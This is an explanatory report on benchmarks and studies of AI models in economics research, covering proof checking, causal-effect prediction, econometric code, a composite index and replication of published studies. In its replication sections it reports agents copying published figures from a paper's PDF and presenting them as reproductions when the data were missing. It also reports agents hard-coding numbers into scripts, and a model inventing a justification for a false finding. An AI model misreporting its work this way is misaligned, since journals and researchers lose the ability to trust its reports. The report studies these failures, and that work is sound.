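Toda goes further and argues that a competent person using ChatGPT Pro would probably outperform a typical referee, because few referees read proofs. His experience with *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth* supports the point about referees, since ten reviewers and advisers at four journals assessed it and he saw no sign that any of them had read the proofs. But these papers can't provide a fair human baseline, because all four passed peer review. The referees who recommended them must have missed or tolerated the flaws, and the test excludes papers whose errors referees caught before publication.

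### Free and paid versions

The free version of ChatGPT made an elementary mistake on Tirole's proof. It showed that some terms of a sequence approach a limit and concluded that the whole sequence does, which is close to the error in Kocherlakota's paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which cost Toda $100 a month, found the missing case after one hint. As with Sumner's test of GPT-4o mini, testing only the free version would have revealed little about the stronger model.

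OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as a version of GPT-5.5 that uses more computing power to think harder. Developers who connect their own software to it pay $180 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), six times the price of GPT-5.5. The extra computing power may explain some of ChatGPT Pro's lead over the other models.

A more expensive AI plan doesn't always include a better model. Toda paid $20 a month for Claude and skipped the $100 plan because it appeared to offer only more use. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, Anthropic's paid plans all give access to the same models, while OpenAI's more expensive plans include more powerful ones. Toda's comparison therefore put OpenAI's premium product against a standard Claude subscription and a free Gemini. It can help readers choose among those three products, but it can't rank the companies' best systems.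 Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance later recommended Gemini Pro in Google AI Studio as the best free option for economic theory, so the free Gemini in Chrome was not even the strongest free version.

### After June 2026

Toda concluded that AI can't yet refute economic theory on its own, but he tested models in May and June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new generations. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of his tests on later models. By October, GPT-6 Astra had proved a result that two leading econometricians had been unable to prove, though this doesn't show that a model can find a mistake in a theorem nobody doubts.

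Repeating the tests on the same papers would now be less informative, because Toda's paper explains all four flaws and links to the conversations about them. It may be in the training data of models trained since June. A tester could instead plant errors in some unpublished proofs, leave others intact, and ask the model only whether anything is wrong.

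## Tests with fixed answers: causal questions, econometric code and a composite index

Toda's four papers were too few to establish a success rate. A fixed-answer test can have thousands of questions, and a program can mark every answer the same way. STEER-ME, which Raman and colleagues published in 2025, is a test of this kind for textbook microeconomics. Newer tests are closer to research. One covers the findings of published studies, another covers econometric code, and a third combines general benchmarks into a single score for economics.

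### Predicting what a study found

In *EconCausal*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) turned 2,595 published studies into 10,490 statements of cause and effect. Each statement names a treatment, an outcome and a setting, and has one of four labels. A plus or minus means the treatment significantly increased or decreased the outcome. "None" means the study found no statistically significant effect, and "mixed" means the effect differed between groups or between equally important results.

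The studies began as working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed its causal claims. A claim was kept if it appeared in at least two readings, and it received the label that most readings gave it. A language model then described the setting in up to 100 words, without revealing the result. Three other models scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six criteria, such as whether the label matched the paper's preferred estimate. Low-scoring statements, 27% of the total, were dropped.

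Models therefore wrote and filtered almost the whole answer key. Three economics professors checked 206 statements and approved 87% of those that had passed the filter. Labels were rarely the problem, since about 98% of the statements scored at least 2 out of 3 on the label criterion.

The benchmark has three tasks, which Lee and colleagues illustrate with the same question about government spending.

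| Task | What the model sees | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of a US study of stimulus checks and government spending, with deficit finance and supportive monetary policy | The sign of the effect of higher government spending on total output |
| 2 | The same, plus another US study, covering 1955 to 2014, and its finding that spending raises output (+) | The same sign |
| 3 | The same as Task 2, except that the other study's finding appears as − | The same sign |

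The Task 3 prompt does not warn the model that the finding is false. GPT-5.2 answered plus all three times. On Task 3, it made up a reason for the minus, which nobody had found. It suggested that the other study emphasised monetary policy that offset the spending.

### The pull of a related study

The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, tests 19 models. Twelve are closed (available only through their developers) and seven are open (free to download). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of them. The last row is for a program that always copies the sign of the other study.

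| | Task 1, economics | Task 2 | Task 2, when the two studies disagree | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 90.6 | 80.6 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9 | 86.3 | 62.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 80.2 | 61.3 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 64.6 | 33.9 | 40.4 |
| Average of 12 closed models | 73.4 | 77.9 | 50.7 | 63.7 |
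| Average of 7 open models | 61.3 | 69.4 | 33.2 | 50.1 |
| Copying the other study | – | 70.1 | 0 | 10.0 |

All these models have successors, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. The test has also changed since an earlier version of the paper, which reported that accuracy "collapses to 37%" on Task 3 but used a smaller set of pairs, matched in a different way.

Copying does well on Task 2 because the two studies have the same sign in 291 of the 415 pairs. The open models score slightly worse on average than copying would. The other 124 pairs are more informative because a model can get them right only by predicting that the effect differs between the two settings.

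Lee and colleagues also asked the same questions without the other study in the prompt. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but including the other study raised accuracy from 83% to 88% when the two studies agreed and lowered it from 56% to 44% when they disagreed. Including an unrelated study lowered accuracy by about four points in both cases, so the extra text alone can't explain the pattern. An economist who asks a model about a policy in one country and mentions a study from another may get the other study's answer back.

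The models also rarely predict that a treatment had no effect. On the economics questions in Task 1, they identified 80% of the positive effects and 66% of the negative ones on average, but only 18% of the null results and 14% of the mixed ones. Null results are hard to predict partly because the label "none" depends on statistical significance. An estimated effect of 2% is significant if its standard error is 0.5 points but not if it is 1.5, and the standard error depends on the amount of data as well as on the economics. A short description of the setting may not contain enough information to predict whether an effect will be significant.

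### Three economists, ten questions each

Lee and colleagues asked three economists to answer ten questions from each task, with the same information as the models.

| | Economists | Closed models, same questions | Closed models, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% | 73.4% |
| Task 1, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% | 72.9% |
| Task 2 | 70.0% | 68.9% | 77.9% |
| Task 2, when the two studies disagree | 47.2% | 36.3% | 50.7% |
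| Task 3 | 23.3% | 50.3% | 63.7% |

The Task 3 result invites the headline that AI is twice as good as economists, but 23.3% is seven correct answers out of 30. One way to see how little that pins down is to find every true success rate *p* for which seven out of 30 would be an unsurprising result, meaning within 1.96 standard errors:

|7/30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30).

The economists' score on these questions is compatible with any true rate from about 12% to 41%. The closed models' 50.3% is above that range, so they probably did better, but the gap could be anything from 9 to 38 points. On Task 2, the economists got 21 out of 30, which is compatible with 52% to 83%, so that comparison can't show who is better.

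Even these ranges are too narrow because they treat the 30 answers as independent. All three economists answered five of the same questions, so the 30 answers cover only 20 different questions. If three answers to the same question count as one, the Task 3 range widens to about 10% to 45%. The questions were also unrepresentative. The last two columns of the table show that the closed models scored lower on the economists' Task 3 questions than on the rest of the test.

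Three economists are also too few to represent the profession. They had checked the dataset more than eight months earlier, and two of them co-wrote the paper. They had different specialities, and the questions weren't limited to their own fields. Lee and colleagues say the comparison doesn't establish a general ranking of people and models.

### When trusting the evidence lowers the score

With four possible answers, guessing would score 25% on average. The economists did no better than that on Task 3, although they scored 70% on Task 2. The main difference between the tasks is that Task 3 gives a false sign for the other study's result.

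An economist who trusts the other study will get only 124 of 1,245 questions right, or 10%. In the 291 pairs where the studies agree, all three false signs are also wrong for the target study. In the other 124 pairs, one of the three is right. Trusting a reported finding is usually reasonable, though, and the same strategy scores 70% on Task 2.

The models' behaviour also suggests that a model can score low on Task 3 because it gives weight to the evidence. In a test on 100 questions, Lee and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 models from low to high and switched on extended thinking in Claude Haiku. Accuracy on Task 3 fell by 9.7 points on average, and agreement with the false sign rose by the same amount. Accuracy on Task 2 hardly changed.

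Recognising a false report is still a useful research skill, since published papers contain errors and AI tools can invent findings. A researcher with that skill would say that the reported sign looks wrong and ask to see the study. But Task 3 gives no credit for this, and a model can get full marks by ignoring the study or, as GPT-5.2 did, by inventing an explanation for its result.

A model can also get full marks by remembering what the target study found. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest on Task 3, could name the title, an author and the journal for 78% of 68 studies from their descriptions alone, while GPT-5.2 could do so for 7%. However, models were not reliably more accurate on the papers they could name. Lee and colleagues also tried Task 2 on 101 pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025. The closed models scored 4.7 points lower on average, and the open ones scored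 one point higher. Memory therefore probably explains only a small part of the scores on Task 2, although a model may remember a finding without being able to name the paper.

### From 16 failures to three without a new model

Writing estimation code is closer to economists' daily work than guessing the sign of an effect. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested six models on 40 statistical and econometric tasks in Stata, R and Python. The setups ranged from a chatbot that only wrote a script to an agent that could run its script, revise it and decide when it was finished. Some prompts also included an example of related code.

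The chatbot succeeded 84% of the time and the agent 97%, so the failure rate fell by about 80%, from 16% to 3%. Both used the same models, and only the scaffold differed. Someone who saw a score of 84% one year and 97% the next could easily attribute the improvement to a much better model.

Most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script, and the agent's additional freedom added much less. The agent also reduced the differences between models and made the example and the choice of language matter less. In a version of the study with only two models, Galiani and colleagues found that success rose from 79% to the same 97%.

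An agent run cost 3.4 times as much as a chatbot run. Each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model, which is far less than paying an economist to fix the script.

### Loud and silent failures

Galiani and colleagues call a failure *loud* if the script doesn't run or doesn't return every result. A silent failure returns a wrong value. These two lines of Stata are meant to calculate the share of workers who earn more than $20 an hour:

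```
generate high = hourly_wage > 20
summarize high
```

If the code refers to `hourly_wage` but the column is called `wage_hr`, Stata stops with an error saying that `hourly_wage` was not found. An agent can read the message, look up the right name and try again.

Now suppose the name is right, but the file has ten workers, of whom four earn more than $20, four earn less and two have no recorded wage. Stata treats a missing number as larger than any other number, so it counts the last two as high earners and gives an average of 0.6. The correct share among workers with known wages is 0.5. An average of 0.6 looks plausible, so an agent has no particular reason to revise the code. Adding `if !missing(hourly_wage)` to the end of the first line fixes the error.

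The same mistake has different consequences in other languages. In pandas, the usual Python library for data tables, the comparison counts the two workers as low earners and gives 0.4. In R, the average comes out as missing unless the user excludes the blanks, which at least draws attention to the problem.

The agent removed almost all the loud failures in the study but only about half of the silent ones. Suppose 110 of 1,000 chatbot scripts fail loudly and 50 fail silently, matching the 16% failure rate. If the agent leaves five loud failures and 25 silent ones, the failure rate falls to 3%. The silent share of failures rises from 31% to 83%, even though the number of silent failures halves.

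An economist should therefore trust the agent's code more, because with these numbers 5.6% of the chatbot scripts that seem to work are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the agent's. But the economist can no longer rely on error messages to find mistakes, and has to check code that seems fine.

Other studies also find wrong answers in code that runs. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) examines 20 scripts that OpenAI's Codex 5.2 wrote to estimate causal effects. Three didn't run, and two of the other 17 produced enormous errors. The causes of such errors included reweighting the sample incorrectly. The testers could measure these errors because they knew the true effects, which an economist working with real data doesn't know.

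Better tools reduce silent failures but don't eliminate them. *DARE* (2026) describes a search tool that helps agents find suitable functions in R. With the tool, incorrect runs fell from 682 to 378 out of 1,000, and runs with wrong numerical or statistical results fell from 358 to 209. Such results were the most common failure both with and without the tool.

Running a model several times is not a reliable check either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave models 50 software tasks and five attempts at each. GPT-5 submitted wrong answers on all five attempts for 19 of the tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, did so for 33. An economist who reruns a model until two answers agree could still end up with a wrong one.

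### A single score for economics

The *Economics Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines the results of several tests into one score. The company based the weights on a US database of what people do in different occupations. Knowledge counts for 30%, with questions from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall. Another 30% comes from the company's *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, in which agents write memos, spreadsheets and presentations for simulated business projects. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes all four components.

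| Component | Weight | Test | What the test contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics knowledge | 30% | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions; the index uses accuracy on the business ones |
| Agentic knowledge work | 30% | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks in four business projects |
| Reasoning | 25% | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard academic questions from many fields |
| Long-context reasoning | 15% | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents in ten fields |

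In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the top three places, with scores of 67, 64 and 63. The three entries are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, so changing that setting moved the score by up to four points.

None of the four tests was built from economics research. Artificial Analysis illustrates the abilities behind the index with examples such as reconciling two studies that reach opposite conclusions about the minimum wage, but these examples aren't questions in the tests. A model could score highly without ever writing a regression for an economics paper. The index is better evidence of general ability at office work and hard questions than of skill at economics research, though that general ability probably helps with economics.

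An overall score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Suppose one model scores 70 on knowledge and 50 on agentic work, another scores 50 and 70, and both score 60 on the other two components. Both get 60 overall, but the first is the better choice for looking up facts and the second for turning data into a report.

In December, for example, Fable 5.2 led the whole index but came third in the agentic component, with a rating of 1,781. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led that component with 1,811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796. These are Elo ratings, which rank models by head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Sonnet's 30-point lead over Fable means it would win about 54% of their comparisons, so an economist might reasonably choose Sonnet for this work if it costs less.

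An Elo rating doesn't show how many tasks a model completed. For its general index, Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. This would give Fable 5.2 a score of 64%, which readers could mistake for the share of tasks it got right. When the test came out in June 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, had met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but the rating alone doesn't show by how much.

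The knowledge component measures only the share of correct answers, so a model that invents an answer gets the same score as one that admits it doesn't know, though economists would much prefer the second. Artificial Analysis measures this difference and gives it 5% of the weight in its general index, but leaves it out of its economics index. It also advises people with a specific use in mind that the individual results may be more informative than the overall score.

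### What an answer key can settle

Fixed-answer tests are best at measuring the effect of a single change. Galiani and colleagues could attribute the fall in failures to the scaffold because the models and tasks stayed the same. Lee and colleagues asked the same questions with and without a related study, so they could show that the study misleads models. Expert reports seldom make such controlled comparisons, and Gans's year with reasoning models could not have shown that an agent removes only half of the silent failures.

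A test can have an answer key only if somebody already knows the answer, which rules out open problems like Andrews and Mikusheva's. The question must also specify everything needed to reach a single answer. A program can check the coefficient if the task is to compare employment in two given neighbouring states before and after one raises its minimum wage. But an economist first has to decide whether the neighbouring state is a fair comparison, and several choices may be defensible. Study designs and research questions have no answer key.

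Short tasks also don't reveal errors that carry over from one step of a project to the next. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests from real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They built on mistakes they hadn't noticed, and when asked to review code, they could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

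Even tests that simulate long projects may not measure how early mistakes affect later work. In AA-Briefcase, a project lasts several weeks, but Artificial Analysis runs each task separately, and later tasks may start from standard files that every model receives. This means a mistake in week one can't affect the work in week four. In an economist's project, the two workers with missing wages would still be counted as high earners in every later table.

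## Reproducing published results, with and without the original code

Reproducing a whole study takes much longer than writing one piece of estimation code, but the output can still be checked against the published results. Economists also pay people to do this work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals.

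An AI model can reproduce a study by running the study's original code or by writing new code from the paper's description of its methods. Running the original code mainly tests whether the model can get someone else's code to work. Writing new code also tests whether the model understands the methods and whether the paper describes them fully.

### The AI Replication Games

In 2024, Brodeur and colleagues held seven one-day events called the AI Replication Games. The 288 participants ranged from master's students to professors. The organisers randomly divided them into 103 teams of about three, then randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, and the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to upload the article, data and code to ChatGPT without examining them, and follow its guidance.

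Each team had seven hours with the original data and code from a published study in economics, political science or psychology. It had to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors and propose up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result depends on a particular choice.

In earlier work, the organisers had found errors in the code, such as badly merged datasets and control variables that did not match the article. They had not made these errors public, so neither the participants nor ChatGPT could look them up. In the table, a major error is one that could affect the study's claims.

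| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Average time taken by successful teams | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

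AI-led teams reproduced the published results in only 13 of 35 attempts (37%), although the task required little economics. Three of the organisers had done it beforehand with minimal changes, such as correcting file paths. But ChatGPT's built-in tools ran Python, while the studies' code was in Stata or R, and members of AI-led teams described hallucinations and long rounds of debugging. The low success rate may therefore reflect difficulty running the code more than a poor understanding of empirical research. The sample is also small, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 54%.

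ChatGPT did not measurably help people who could look at the files themselves. The AI-assisted teams took 11 minutes longer on average than the human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In focus groups the following April, AI-assisted participants nevertheless reported that ChatGPT had sped up their work. METR's programmers also overestimated how much AI sped up theirs.

The AI-assisted teams also found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimate the gap at about one error per team, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. This is perhaps because people read code less carefully when they also use ChatGPT to read it. But the human-only teams working in Stata did far better than every other group, and the human-only and AI-assisted teams did not clearly differ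 in the share of known errors they missed. Across the experiment, the average team missed 85% of the known errors, so the human baseline for this task is low.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. Error detection has improved since then. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the share of errors found on their benchmark rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026.

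### Running the original code without help

By 2026, coding agents could run many studies' code by themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tests Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex) on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark with 221 questions about 54 published papers. For each paper, the agent receives the original data and code, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the output, such as the value of a particular coefficient to three decimal places.

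| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every question correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Questions with no answer because the agent could not run the code | 0% | 17.8% |

There are about four questions per paper. If Claude Code's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get every question right on about 76% of papers (0.934 to the power of 4.1), which is close to its actual score. The same calculation for Codex gives 14%, well below its actual 35.8%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in particular papers. Codex often could not run a paper's code, for example because an R package was missing or a file path worked only on the original author's computer. It then got every question about that paper wrong. Claude Code solved such problems every time.

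The prompt made a large difference to Codex's score. Codex scored 47.2% with the same prompt as Claude Code, and 62.1%, the figure in the table, with a longer prompt that included instructions for handling missing packages and broken paths.

These scores are poor evidence of how often an agent could reproduce an economics paper. The benchmark covers political science, sociology, psychology and communication, but not economics. Its designers also ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. The exceptions are ten questions whose data are missing, for which the correct answer is "No Data". An agent working through a journal's archive would also have to deal with code that runs but gives slightly different numbers.

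Incomplete files are a common obstacle outside such a selected sample. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) ran an AI workflow on 92 studies that use two-stage least squares. It succeeded for 87%, and incomplete materials caused the failures. Even this sample was favourable, because researchers had already reproduced at least one coefficient by hand in 67 of the studies.

### Could the agents have remembered the answers?

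SocSci-Repro-Bench removed titles, authors' names and other clues from the files, then asked the agents to identify each paper. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11% of the papers, and Codex for none. The agents also did about as well on papers published after their knowledge cutoffs as on earlier ones, with Claude Code scoring 93.3% before and 96.2% after, and Codex 62.9% before and 62.5% after.

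The comparison for Codex depends on the model's training cutoff, which is disputed. The benchmark's designers put it at May 2024, but *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2025 for the same model. If the later date is right, the comparison counts papers from the 15 months in between as new even though the model may have trained on them, which could hide an effect of memorization.

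A test on an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives more reason for concern. Both agents answered every question about its 28 social science papers correctly when the benchmark's files included the papers' titles and authors. After the testers removed these details, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may have used the details to recall or find the answers. But Codex also failed to produce an answer for 16.7% of the anonymised questions, up from none, so editing the files may have made some of the code harder to run.

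### When the paper gives the answer away

An economist who asks an agent to check a study would naturally supply the paper as well as the data and code. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, adding the paper's PDF raised Claude Code's overall score slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5%, and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%. But on the ten unanswerable questions, the PDF reduced Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 63.3% and Codex's from 100% to 90%.

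One of these questions concerns a study of people who cheat on surveys. The study used an American and a German sample, but only the German data are available. An agent that has only the files can work out that they aren't enough to calculate the American cheating rate. If it also has the paper's PDF, it can find the published rate and report it as a reproduction.

Each agent answered the ten questions three times, so Claude Code's 63.3% is 19 correct answers out of 30. That sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. But copying a number is a serious mistake because the result looks exactly like a successful reproduction. A journal that relied on the agent would approve a study that lacks the data needed to check it.

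The testers also tried a prompt that told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex gave up much less often and its overall score rose to 74.1%, but it got only 60% of the unanswerable questions right, compared with 70% for Claude Code. A researcher may steer an agent this way without noticing, for example by asking it to "confirm" a table.

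### Writing new code from a description of the methods

Kohler and colleagues also found that agents often copied published results when they could see them, so they designed a test that hides the results. It uses 48 papers, 29 in economics and 19 in political science. The Institute for Replication, a research network that checks published studies, had already classified all 48 as fully reproducible with the original code. The test has four steps:

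1. A language model reads the paper and describes the data, the sample and the regressions, leaving out the results. A model also copies the published tables, and the system blanks out their numbers.
2. An agent receives the description, the blank tables and the original data. It writes a Python script to fill in each table, without access to the paper or the original code.
3. A program compares the agent's numbers with the published ones, cell by cell.
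4. Another agent, which can see the paper and both sets of code, looks for the causes of the mismatches.

The agents ran on computers that also held the paper and the original code, so Kohler and colleagues searched the agents' logs for access to forbidden files and websites. They inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any in which they found a leak. They also had a model check whether scripts contained numbers that the agent had typed in instead of calculating. The 42 runs with signs of this received lower grades on average than the 293 clean runs, so typed-in numbers are unlikely to explain the agents' success.

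### A B and an E for equally large errors

The program grades each number by its percentage distance from the published one. A difference below 2% earns an A, below 20% a B, below 40% a C and below 60% a D. Anything further off, or with the wrong sign, gets an E, and a missing number gets an F. (Published values very close to zero have separate rules.)

Suppose an agent tries to reproduce a paper's estimates of the effects of a training course and a reference letter on log wages.

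| | Published estimate | Standard error | Agent's estimate | Difference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 12%, or 0.6 standard errors | B |
| Reference letter | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 75%, or 0.6 standard errors | E |

Both of the agent's estimates are off by 0.006. The second gets an E only because the published effect is small. An economist would draw the same conclusion from 0.008 and 0.014, since neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The program counts a B as 4 points and an E as 1, so a table with only these two estimates would average 2.5 and get a C.

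Percentage grades can also be too generous. If the course's effect had a standard error of 0.001, as it might in a study of millions of tax records, the agent's estimate would be six standard errors off and would still earn a B.

Measuring the gap between the agent's estimate and the published one in standard errors also has a weakness. The agent uses the same data as the original authors, so sampling error can't explain a mismatch. If the method involves no random numbers, the same calculation would give exactly the published estimate. An estimate within one standard error of the published one may lead to the same conclusion, but it doesn't show that the agent wrote the right code.

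The results depend heavily on the standard used. For the best agent, more than 80% of the coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones, but no agent got an A on more than about a quarter of its tables, or an A or B on more than about 60%. Similarly, in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model's reanalysis came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size for 24% of the studies, and within 0.20 for 50%.

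### Getting the sign right

The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the agent. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time, only seven percentage points less than the weakest agent.

The figures also leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce. The best agent on this measure produced 86% of the coefficients it was assessed on and got the sign right for 91% of those, or about 78% of the total. The table and paper grades leave out missing numbers too. When Kohler and colleagues counted them as failures, a different agent ranked first on the paper grades.

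Economics papers received lower grades than political science papers. Kohler and colleagues warn against treating this as a general difference between the disciplines, because their papers aren't a random sample. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that SocSci-Repro-Bench's scores would carry over to economics.

Repeated runs gave similar grades but often different estimates. Two of the agents worked through 20 papers three times each, and more than 80% of tables received grades within one letter of each other. But when Kohler and colleagues compared the same coefficient across two runs, the estimates differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25% to 32% of cases. One run is therefore not enough for an economist who plans to rely on a particular coefficient.

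To test for contamination, Kohler and colleagues compared the agents' performance on five papers from the *Economic Journal* published before August 2025 and five published later. The agents did slightly better on the later papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten papers, the test can rule out only a very large effect of memorization.

### One model in different scaffolds

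GPT-5.4 had both the best and worst results for signs, depending on the scaffold. It got 91% of the signs right in OpenCode but only 75% in mini-SWE-agent, both of which are open-source scaffolds. It also did better in OpenCode than in OpenAI's own Codex. Comparing an older model in OpenCode with GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent could therefore make it look as if models were getting worse. The scaffold also mattered in the short econometric tasks that Galiani and colleagues tested.

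Part of OpenCode's advantage may come from effort. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 made more than twice as many tool calls as any other agent, read many more files, took longer and cost more. Across all agents, those that generated twice as much text on a paper scored 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale. Within the same combination of model and scaffold, the difference was 0.10 points and could be due to chance. Effort wasn't randomly assigned, so these comparisons can't show how much a larger budget would have helped the weaker agents.

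### Sharing the blame between agents and papers

Kohler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to trace mismatches to their sources. It attributed the largest share to the papers, which often left out details the agent needed, and the second-largest to the agents. Other mismatches came from missing data or from mistakes in the methods description produced in the first step.

The text of one economics paper, for example, does not explain how the data identify the Democratic party. Claude Code treated party 100 as the Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly used party 200. Another paper reports an *F* statistic without specifying which version. Claude Code used the version that its Python library provided, while GPT-5.4 calculated the Kleibergen–Paap version, which matches the original Stata code.

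Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a summary of this study from *The Economist*, which attributes the discrepancies "in roughly equal measure" to problems with the AI and with the human work. The magazine adds that with better models, the human work accounted for a larger share.

The split depends on the judge, so calling it "roughly equal" is defensible but more definite than the evidence allows. Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge the same 334 mismatches. GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% of them to the agent, and Claude attributed 44.6%. Neither figure includes mistakes in the description of the methods, which are also the AI system's fault. When people checked a small sample, they confirmed 33 of 49 labels, rejected six and were unsure about ten. Two people who rated the labels for the same 27 cases agreed on only 13.

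The tendency for mismatches to come from human error is real, but its strength depends on the agent's scaffold as well as its model. When GPT-5.4 judged mismatches from its own runs, it attributed 50% of them to the agent if the runs used mini-SWE-agent, but only 16% if they used OpenCode.

The human share of mismatches can also rise without better agents finding more human errors. Suppose a weak agent has 50 mismatches from its own mistakes and 50 from unclear papers. A stronger agent makes only ten mistakes and correctly guesses what the authors meant in ten of the unclear cases, leaving 40. The human share rises from 50% to 80%, even though the number of mismatches caused by unclear papers falls.

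The phrase "problems with human work" could also mislead. All 48 studies reproduce with their original code, and an incomplete description does not make a finding false. These cases show that many papers don't include enough information for someone else to repeat the analysis, though the code usually supplies the missing details.

### Discrepancies in 3,460 articles

Schwartz and colleagues applied AI to a much larger collection, the available data and code for 4,452 articles published since 2000 in the five leading general-interest economics journals. Their workflow reruns the original calculations and compares the output with the published numbers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles (78%) or their appendices.

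That figure counts flagged articles, not confirmed errors. Neither the abstract nor the introduction gives the number of flags that a person confirmed, so readers can't tell from the figure how many articles contain mistakes. A single mistyped digit in an appendix or a mistake by the AI could get an article flagged. Schwartz and colleagues say the work is ongoing and the calculations for appendices are less complete than those for the articles. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

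Even a very accurate system could produce a figure this high by mistake, because an article contains so many numbers. The tables in Kohler and colleagues' 48 papers contain an average of 296 numbers per paper. Suppose a system wrongly flags one correct number in 200, independently of the others. It would flag at least one number in 1 − 0.995²⁹⁶, or 77%, of articles with 296 numbers, even if all the numbers were correct.

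The calculation shows why a count of flagged articles needs a measured false-alarm rate. It doesn't show that the flags are wrong, and discrepancies may well be common. Of 109 papers in the Institute for Replication's collection, only 59 had the top rating for reproducibility. To measure the false-alarm rate, Schwartz and colleagues, or somebody else, could ask people who know the methods to check a random sample of flags, and let the original authors reply. Checking a sample of articles without flags would show how much the system misses.

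*The Economist* and Refine, the reviewing tool that missed the flaw in Tirole's paper, checked 100 recently accepted articles from the same five journals. According to the passage Cowen quotes, they flagged 4,158 issues, but only about one article in ten had a grave error. Their method differed from that of Schwartz and colleagues, so the proportion may not apply to the latter's flags.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a pipeline that rebuilt published studies. In 271 papers, the pipeline's estimate differed from the published one by more than 10% and by more than rounding could explain. An auditor within the pipeline found mistakes by the pipeline itself that were more than minor in 24 of these cases, and 14 of the 24 passed the check after corrections. The remaining mismatches could come from errors in the papers, incomplete descriptions,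 different data or mistakes that the auditor missed.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested how fragile the published results are. In 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested, removing a single unit, such as one person or one country, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. However, that estimate need not be the article's main one, and small estimates can change by large percentages. If removing one person moves an effect from 0.002 to 0.005, the change is 150%, although both effects may be negligible in practice.

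Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) found more reassuring results when human researchers reanalysed 110 studies, 79 of them in economics. In their robustness checks, 72% of statistically significant estimates remained significant with the same sign, and the median effect was 99% of the published one.

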